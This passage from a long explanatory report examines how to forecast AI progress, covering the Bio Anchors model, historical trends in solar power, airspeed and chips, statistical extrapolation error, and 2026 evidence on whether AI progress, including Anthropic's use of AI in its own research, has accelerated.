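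Erdil's alternative estimate starts from the human brain, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about 10²⁴ operations to train. Leading AI systems have already used more than that in training, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil supposes that researchers have used up to 10³⁰ so far and will use a thousand times more by 2030. If they are equally likely to find such an algorithm at each power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, they have a 3 in 15, or 20%, chance of finding it by 2030. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because AI could make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

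This calculation avoids anchoring on what AI can do now, but it depends heavily on a number that no one knows. If the search needed at most 10³⁶ operations, the chance by 2030 would be 50% instead of 20%. An earlier, more elaborate forecast of the same type had the same problem.

### Bio Anchors and one wrong number

In 2020, Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI With Biological Anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, gave a median date of about 2052 for AI that can do everything people can. Cotra used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when someone could afford that much. She measured it in "effective computation", the number of operations multiplied by how much better algorithms have made each one.

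AI of that kind doesn't exist yet, so the predicted date can't be checked, but several of the model's assumptions can. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares them with Epoch's data, drawing on a report card by John Crox. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. Effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

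A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that effective computation must grow by a factor of 10¹², about the increase required in the model, and that it grows at a constant rate.

| Assumptions corrected | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Physical computation only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

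Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes nearly all of the error. At the assumed growth rate, a tenfold error in the amount of computation required changes the date by less than two years. Critics in 2020 nevertheless spent much more effort on the estimates of that requirement, which looked strange because one of them included every nematode worm that had ever lived. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

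Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Later work found that progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy, so even 68% would have been much too low.

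Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for entering algorithmic progress as a single number rather than a range. With a range, the model would have assigned a higher probability to early dates, and a formal test might have shown how strongly the result depended on this one input. With the single number, it assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

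A reader of Astral Codex Ten offered a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's conclusion in advance. The reader suspects that if she had used a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that she had little choice of estimate because hardly any research on algorithmic progress existed in 2020. The reader pointed out that Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022 by changing several other parts of the model, so she could have adjusted more than that one estimate. The exchange didn't settle the matter, since outsiders can't tell an honest revision from a socially convenient one.

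## What do past technology trends show about when growth bends?

Most forecasters who misjudged AI chose the wrong growth rate, and they had only a few years of data to base it on. Other technologies have longer records. Some of those trends continued for decades after experts expected them to flatten, and at least one stopped and never resumed.

### Two decades of flat projections for solar power

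The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments, publishes projections every year in its World Energy Outlook. In a famous chart, Dutch energy researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted its successive projections of solar installations against the actual figures. Actual installations curve upward, while each year's projection starts from a higher point on that curve and stays nearly flat.

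| Date of projection | What the IEA projected | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) added in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 |
| Early 2016 | About 50 GW a year, levelling off and declining from 2017 | 452 GW in 2023 |
| 2018 | A steady decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 595 GW in 2024 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | A peak of 657 GW a year in 2040 | 664 GW in 2025 |

The first row comes from Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace. ScienceAlert reports the 2016 projection, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports the 2018 one. The recent outcomes come from pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). In pv magazine, three researchers at LUT University in Finland checked every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and found that the agency was largely right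 about total energy demand but far too low on solar. The net-zero scenario had the highest solar capacity of any they examined, and the world passed that scenario's peak rate 15 years early.

The IEA defends its scenarios by saying they aren't predictions, as Hoekstra reports in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). The 2024 outlook includes the same disclaimer, according to Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*. The defence has some force because the main scenario in the 2018 outlook assumed that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. A government that adopted stronger policies would therefore not have proved the scenario wrong.

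But annual solar installations can keep growing without new policy, because panels get cheaper as more are made. Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that panels have become 20–25% cheaper each time cumulative production doubled. The world had about 500 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for two decades would multiply that by five, which is 2.3 doublings, and make panels 40–49% cheaper. The scenario therefore implied that buyers would want no more panels a year even after prices fell that far.

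The defence also doesn't cover the IEA's actual forecasts, which were too low. Carbon Brief's *Exceptional new normal* reports that in 2021 the agency raised its growth forecast for wind and solar by 25% within six months, partly because the pandemic had done less damage than it expected. Commercial forecasters made similar errors. In 2019, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual solar installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Actual installations in 2024 were almost five times that amount.

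### Solar growth bends in 2026

Annual solar additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. In June 2026, the trade body SolarPower Europe forecast that they would fall 8% that year, to 612 GW. RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* calls this the first contraction in over 20 years, but Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that GlobalData counts it as the first since 2018. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF had cut its own forecast to 556 GW by the end of November. China had replaced fixed payments for solar power with competitive auctions, and many countries had more electricity at midday than they could use.

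A forecaster who predicts every year that growth will level off will eventually be right. When solar growth did level off, annual additions were more than a hundred times what the IEA's early outlooks had projected for 2015. The levelling-off may not last, since SolarPower Europe expects growth to resume in 2027 and annual additions to reach 864 GW by 2030.

Whether solar growth has bent also depends on the measure. Annual additions are falling, but total installed capacity is still growing exponentially, though more slowly. It passed 3,000 GW in early 2026 after tripling in four years, a growth rate of about 32% a year. Adding another 556–612 GW would increase it by about a fifth.

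People who extended the curve made large errors too. In 2015, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond noted that the trend in solar capacity, if it continued, could bring solar to 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2025, solar supplied about 9% of electricity, and electricity is only part of energy consumption. The extrapolation was far too high, although Farmer and Lafond had warned that it came without good error estimates. The IEA's critics were right that growth would continue, but it did not continue at the old rate.

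### Airspeed and computer chips

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes airspeed records from 1903 to 1976. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat it by a wide margin. Growth then averaged 129 mph a year, but that pace can't have lasted until 1976, because 20 years of it would have added more than the final record of about 2,190 mph (3,500 km/h). The record hasn't risen since 1976, though even at the pre-1956 pace it would have gained another 800 mph by now.

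Astral Codex Ten describes the history of the airspeed record as three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop another. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 flew more than twice as fast in 1967, but that flight didn't count for the record because a bomber had to carry the X-15 into the air.

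Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a computer chip would double every two years. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power, so "Moore's law" came to mean all these improvements together. These improvements stopped coming together in about 2005, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough to offset the heat from packing transistors more tightly. Intel's fastest chip ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and 6.2 gigahertz twenty years later, while doubling every two years would have taken it to nearly 4,000 gigahertz.

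Transistor counts kept rising. The Pentium 4 of early 2004 had 125 million, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, which is about nine doublings in 18 years, almost exactly Moore's rate. But the H100 is also about seven times as large, so transistors per square millimetre rose only about 88-fold, doubling every 2.8 years. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of chip, but it shows how a trend can continue on one measure, slow on another and nearly stop on a third. Measures of AI progress also diverged after GPT-4, when OpenAI's perplexity figures barely moved while METR's time horizon kept doubling.

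### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Airspeed grew for 70 years although no single type of engine did. The mathematics behind this is simple. Suppose each new technology follows the same S-shaped path as the previous one, but starts T years later and has a ceiling K times as high. If the sequence is endless, and each technology at first grows faster than the total, then total performance S obeys

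S(t + T) = K·S(t)

Performance rises by the same factor, K, every T years. Apart from fluctuations within each period, this is exponential growth at a rate of ln K / T. The rate is higher when new technologies arrive more often or when each one brings a larger improvement.

The table adds up the logistic curves of three technologies, which have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 and an initial growth rate of 0.5 a year each. In the first version, the technologies reach half their ceilings in years 10, 20 and 30. In the second version, the third technology arrives ten years later.

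| Year | All on time | Third technology late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 17 | 17 |
| 20 | 67 | 60 |
| 25 | 178 | 103 |
| 30 | 609 | 116 |

When all three arrive on time, performance roughly triples every five years, and someone who saw only the total would call the growth exponential. The two versions differ by about a tenth in year 20 and by a factor of five in year 30.

The equation doesn't guarantee that the next technology will arrive after T years. A common argument that it will is that the reward for inventing a replacement rises as the old method slows, which draws money and talent to the search. Analysts can also list the methods that are about to run out but not the ones nobody has invented yet, so they overestimate obstacles. This is a good reason not to predict a bend just because one method is nearing its limit. But incentives can fail to produce a replacement, as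 they did for faster aircraft, and even strong incentives don't determine when a discovery will happen.

### How often do trends jump?

AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies suddenly jump ahead of their trends, as evidence about whether AI might. It calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year, and five years after the last record of 600 units someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure plainly departed from it.

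*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. They included the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share isn't a base rate for technology in general. It calls its figures a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post that surveys a different set of technologies, counts big discontinuities in 12 of 50. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post suggests they might, the share would be 8%.

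The estimate depends as much on the period covered as on the choice of trends. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or about one jump per decade for every hundred trends. But some of its trends go back thousands of years, when records were few and change was slow, so this figure could easily be too low for a modern technology. Neither 32% nor 1% is a good estimate of the chance that AI capability will jump before 2036.

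Some jumps in one measure came from steady progress in another. Aircraft got steadily faster, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then, planes were much faster than ships, so the first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks someone watching the trends in rocket speed and range could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957.

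For a ten-year forecast, a lasting change in the growth rate can matter more than a single jump. AI Impacts found several such changes. After printing reached Europe, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year until physicists discovered a new family of materials in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. Grace thinks this discovery brought a new rate of progress more than a one-off jump.

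Super-exponential growth described past ship sizes better than exponential growth did, but it predicted later sizes badly. In 1858, Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11–13 years ahead of that curve. The ship lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

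### How wrong does a simple extrapolation get?

Farmer and Lafond tested trend extrapolation on many technologies at once. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They modelled the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

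The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks are permanent in this model. After a lucky year, cost continues from its new level instead of returning to an old trend line, so forecasts further ahead are less certain.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last m yearly changes and assumed that this average would continue. The error has two parts. Future shocks add up, contributing a variance of σ²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/m, and a forecast τ years ahead multiplies that error by τ, which adds σ²τ²/m. The total variance is

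σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

With seven years of data, the variance of the forecast error one year ahead is σ²·(1 + 1/7), so the typical error is about 1.07σ. Ten years ahead, the variance is σ²·(10 + 100/7), and the typical error is about 4.9σ. Future shocks account for most of the one-year variance, but nearly 60% of the ten-year variance comes from not knowing the true growth rate. These figures assume that σ is known. If a forecaster estimates σ from the same seven years, the typical errors are about 22% larger relative to that estimate.

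Because y is a logarithm, an error of 4.9σ in y means the forecast is off by a factor of e^(4.9σ). Solar panels had a σ of 0.15, so the typical ten-year error is about a factor of 2 in either direction. Transistors had a σ of 0.24, which gives a factor of about 3. DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest, had a σ of 0.83, which gives a factor of about 60. In general, the faster a technology improved, the more erratic its progress was.

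In their main test, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from every possible past date, each using only five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast's length in about the way the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years each tended to come in runs. A version of the model in which 63% of each year's shock carries over to the next fitted the errors well. With seven years of data, this version predicts a typical ten-year error of about 6.5σ, compared with 4.9σ without the carryover.

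The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer ranges, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though fewer technologies had enough data to test this. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some trends broke, but the forecast errors already include those breaks. Farmer and Lafond conclude that the breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look better than it is. One of the 13 left out was nuclear power, whose cost rose, and a forecaster in the 1960s couldn't have known to exclude it.

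Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units made instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one method was badly wrong, the other usually was too, in the same direction and by a similar amount. Checking a date-based forecast against Wright's law therefore adds little reassurance, because the two may share the same error.

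### How far does AI resemble these cases?

AI most resembles past technologies in how it has grown: its progress forms a fairly straight line on a log plot, and new methods take over as old ones slow down. METR's series also covers about seven years, so the worked example applies to it directly. Even if nothing about AI progress changes, seven years of data is too little to measure its growth rate precisely enough for a good ten-year forecast.

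The formula may still understate the uncertainty for AI. Farmer and Lafond tested it on costs, and a dollar per watt means much the same in 1980 as in 2010. They say finding such stable units is a problem throughout technological forecasting, and AI capability has no agreed unit. They also suspect that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does. AI capability has depended on companies buying vastly more computation, so it is partly a trend in spending, like solar installations.

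The evidence on jumps in AI itself is thin. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none when AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the deep-learning boom, but the contest had only two earlier years of results, too few to establish much of a trend. The 2022 leap on the MATH benchmark shows that AI scores can rise abruptly on a narrower test.

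The timing of new methods is even harder to judge. Scaling up pretraining drove progress until about 2023, and then reasoning training took over. We can learn almost nothing from a single change of method about how long the next one usually takes. Aircraft went through several generations of engine before the speed record stopped rising, and nobody could have predicted from that history that another wouldn't follow.

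Knowing why a trend might bend can help more than studying its shape. Chip engineers could calculate how much heat a faster processor would give off, and Astral Codex Ten suggests a good engineer could have worked out the speed limit of the last generation of jet engines. For AI, people can estimate the limits on money, chips and electricity, but nobody can yet calculate how capable current methods could become. None of the older technologies could do any of its own research, so their records can't show what happens when one does.

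## Has AI progress already departed from its trend?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether AI progress had sped up or was about to flatten. Epoch AI dated an acceleration to 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a curve to METR's time horizons that levelled off almost immediately. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier.

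### The acceleration of 2024

The best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The growth rate of time horizons also roughly doubled, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

Anyone who tries enough break dates on a noisy series will find one that seems to fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by testing curves on results it didn't use to fit them. Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from a coding test called WeirdML. In each curve, y is the score and t is the time in years.

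| Curve | Equation | Yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two straight lines | One line for reasoning models and one for the rest | Changes when reasoning models arrive |
| Line with at most one bend | The data determine whether and where it bends | Changes once at most |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
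| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

METR's measure here is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means the time horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows double exponentially.

The test imitates real forecasting. For the ECI, Epoch fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the scores of the next six months. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again and repeated the comparison. A curve flexible enough to follow the noise predicts badly, because the noise in later data is different. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One way spread each gain evenly over the days between two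 record-setting releases, because otherwise more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

Curves that allowed for acceleration predicted better than a single straight line on three of the four measures. The two-line model did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast.

Several of the other curves that bend upward did nearly as well, and they imply very different futures. If the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, it will gain 150 points from 2026 to 2035. If the annual gain instead follows a straight line through 8 points in 2023 and 15 in 2025, the index will gain about 340 points over the same period. Epoch's later data fit the steady rate better, since the best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026.

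The two-line model also had the benefit of hindsight, because Epoch separated reasoning models from the rest after it was clear that they had done well. Nobody could have drawn the second line in early 2024. The test is therefore good evidence that the pace changed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change from the curve.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in slope.

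The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can use these checks as the reward in reinforcement learning, so reasoning training should help most in these subjects. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

This pattern supports reasoning training as the cause. The timing does too, because the best scores began to climb when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. But "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within months of one another. Models began to write out intermediate steps, companies did far more reinforcement learning, and models used more computation to answer each question. Epoch's comparison can't separate the effects of these changes, and the gains from each might end at different times.

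Errors in METR's measurements of how long tasks take people probably don't explain the change in time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounting for uncertainty in the human times and for people who failed a task. Including the failures raised time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a log plot up or down without changing its slope.

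ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that would affect the slope. The people METR timed on the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. In that case, time horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

If the change in 2024 lasts, AI capability could grow faster in the next decade than in the last without any further acceleration. There are no ECI scores for 2016, but suppose the index had risen by 8 points a year from then until April 2024 and by 15 a year afterwards. It would have gained about 92 points by the start of 2026. Ten more years at 15 points a year would add 150, and an average of about 9 a year would be enough to match the previous decade.

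### The plateau that didn't arrive

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data fitted a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Their simpler model is a single logistic curve:

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. The other two parameters set how steep the curve is and when it rises.

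The fitted curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, 6 June 2025, so we can estimate the ceiling by doubling the curve's value on that date. METR measured o3, released in April 2025, at 92 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, at 110 minutes. A curve that passes between those values in June has a ceiling of a little over three hours.

The last model in the paper's data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out the same month with a time horizon of nearly five hours. The Decoder reports that METR had little data on tasks that long and regarded the estimate's upper limit of over 20 hours as probably noise, so that result alone wasn't decisive. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 that spring.

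METR revised its tasks during this period, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by about a third. The same adjustment would put the curve's ceiling at about four and a half hours. The lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is five hours, which is still above that ceiling.

The logistic curve had looked good partly because of how Ge and colleagues scored it. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the curves typically missed by about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon rather than to minutes, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores aren't directly comparable. They also had too few models to hold any back for testing, so they tested the curve only on the data they had used to fit it.

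Their second model multiplies a curve for base abilities by one for reasoning:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

In this version, b and r are both logistic curves that depend on the release date, and r is zero for models that don't reason. The estimated inflection point is 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve. The model therefore allows fast growth well into 2026. In June 2026, however, reasoning is at half its ceiling and base ability is above half of its own. Neither can more than double from there, so in the model the time horizon can never reach four times its value for that month.

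This limit depends on no third component arriving, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade.

Ge and colleagues' theorem about products of logistic curves doesn't fit what happened in 2024. Proportional growth never speeds up in the theorem's simplified model, but METR's series steepened. The model they fitted to the data can speed up for a while because reasoning enters as 1 + γ₂·r. Reasoning has little effect while γ₂·r is far below 1, then adds to growth as γ₂·r rises.

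The later results show that time horizons did not level off at a few hours in 2025. Gains from reasoning training could still run out, as gains from pretraining seemed to. The results also don't confirm METR's original trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three hours in August 2025, so that trend would have brought the record to about five and a half hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice that, although its wide interval just includes five and a half hours.

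### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's staff went into Anthropic expecting to find little acceleration. Research tends to have diminishing returns, and AI progress has depended on using more and more computation. METR therefore reasoned that Anthropic could move much faster only with a remarkable increase in something else.

The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's list of what it could examine, quoted by Zvi, included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld information in a few cases.

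The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

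The data include three unreleased systems that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the confidential material. Most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is rightly wider than the interval for the index, because scatter in the scores is only one possible source of error.

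METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably caused most of the change, and Infobae reports that METR puts the share at about 80%, though this estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen by only 20% without AI, so AI would be making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

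Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

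According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other companies "a road map" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

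Outsiders can see only one published index and must otherwise rely on the judgement of people who have seen the rest of the evidence. That judgement deserves some weight, because METR changed its mind in response to the evidence. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also expected much less this year, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. But METR acknowledges significant disagreement within its team about how to interpret the evidence.

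The estimate could also be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index focuses on easily checked tasks, and because Anthropic may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the estimate could instead be too low.

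The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because Naam found that AI's progress on real research tasks at OpenAI was falling further behind extrapolations of METR's chart. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published its tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

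### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, so the size and cause of the acceleration affect the company. METR disputed Anthropic's account of this risk twice in 2026.

In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) judged in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey had problems with its sample size, framing and the detail of its questions, and METR had earlier shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility of AI accelerating research substantially before automating it completely.

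By September, METR (2026) was considering whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access to the model for ten working days before its release and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Zvi reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with the model.

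The second dispute concerned Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. ETV Bharat quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

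Cotra, who works at METR but says her colleagues did the investigation, went further. She thought, based on their report and the wording of Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish, who is responsible for the policy at Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a separate analysis of where Anthropic stood under the policy.

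McCandlish's reservation matters because the published index can show that progress has sped up, but not why. A company could double its pace by adopting a better training method, with no help from AI, and its benchmark scores would look the same as if AI had caused the speedup.

### One acceleration or two?

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist thinks that may be what happened at Anthropic. After METR published its assessment, nostalgebraist separated the ECI scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models and did not appear in Anthropic's. The growth rate of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but in late 2025, and the change is visible on the ordinary ECI without any unreleased models.

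On this account, each company has sped up once. If the whole industry had sped up twice, the best score would now be rising four times as fast as it did before 2024, and it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one OpenAI had, with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reaching Anthropic later. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to help much.

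METR's position is closer to this than the news coverage might suggest. It says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share of the acceleration has grown since. Its doubt about Anthropic's slow early growth is also consistent with Anthropic having adopted a new method late. METR still attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, partly because of evidence that it can't publish and that nostalgebraist can't examine.

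The size of the acceleration can be challenged in a similar way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways. The data also fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. This matters for a ten-year forecast because a jump raises the level only once. dprkay accepts METR's case that a jump alone doesn't explain the scores. Zvi agrees, but says that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have thought a jump was enough. The 1.63 figure is within METR's interval, so dprkay's estimate is lower than METR's but consistent with it.

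More data should help separate the explanations. If Anthropic only caught up with a method that OpenAI already had, its progress should continue at the new pace and eventually slow as gains from the method run out. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, Anthropic's pace should keep rising, and other companies that use AI heavily should speed up too. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the change, while METR sees hints of further acceleration. One year of scores can't settle this, since an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with both.

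The industry's best ECI score will also become a better test of whether progress has sped up. While Anthropic was behind OpenAI, it could double its pace without affecting that score. nostalgebraist says Anthropic has now taken the lead. If its faster pace lasts, the best score should soon start to rise by much more than 14 points a year.

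## Could AI that does AI research speed up progress further?

If METR has measured Anthropic's pace correctly, the increase could be a boost that soon wears off or the start of a growing acceleration. AI might double the productivity of a company's researchers once, or it might help them build better AI, which makes them more productive again, and so on. A standard model from the economics of innovation shows how different these two cases are.

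### A boost that wears off

Let A be the level of a company's software, measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given capability. If A doubles, the company can train an equally capable system with half the computation. In the model, A grows at the proportional rate

g = c·L^λ·A^(−β)

where L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to added effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace, and if it is lower, some of the added effort goes to waste, for example because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the pace that a given effort can achieve.

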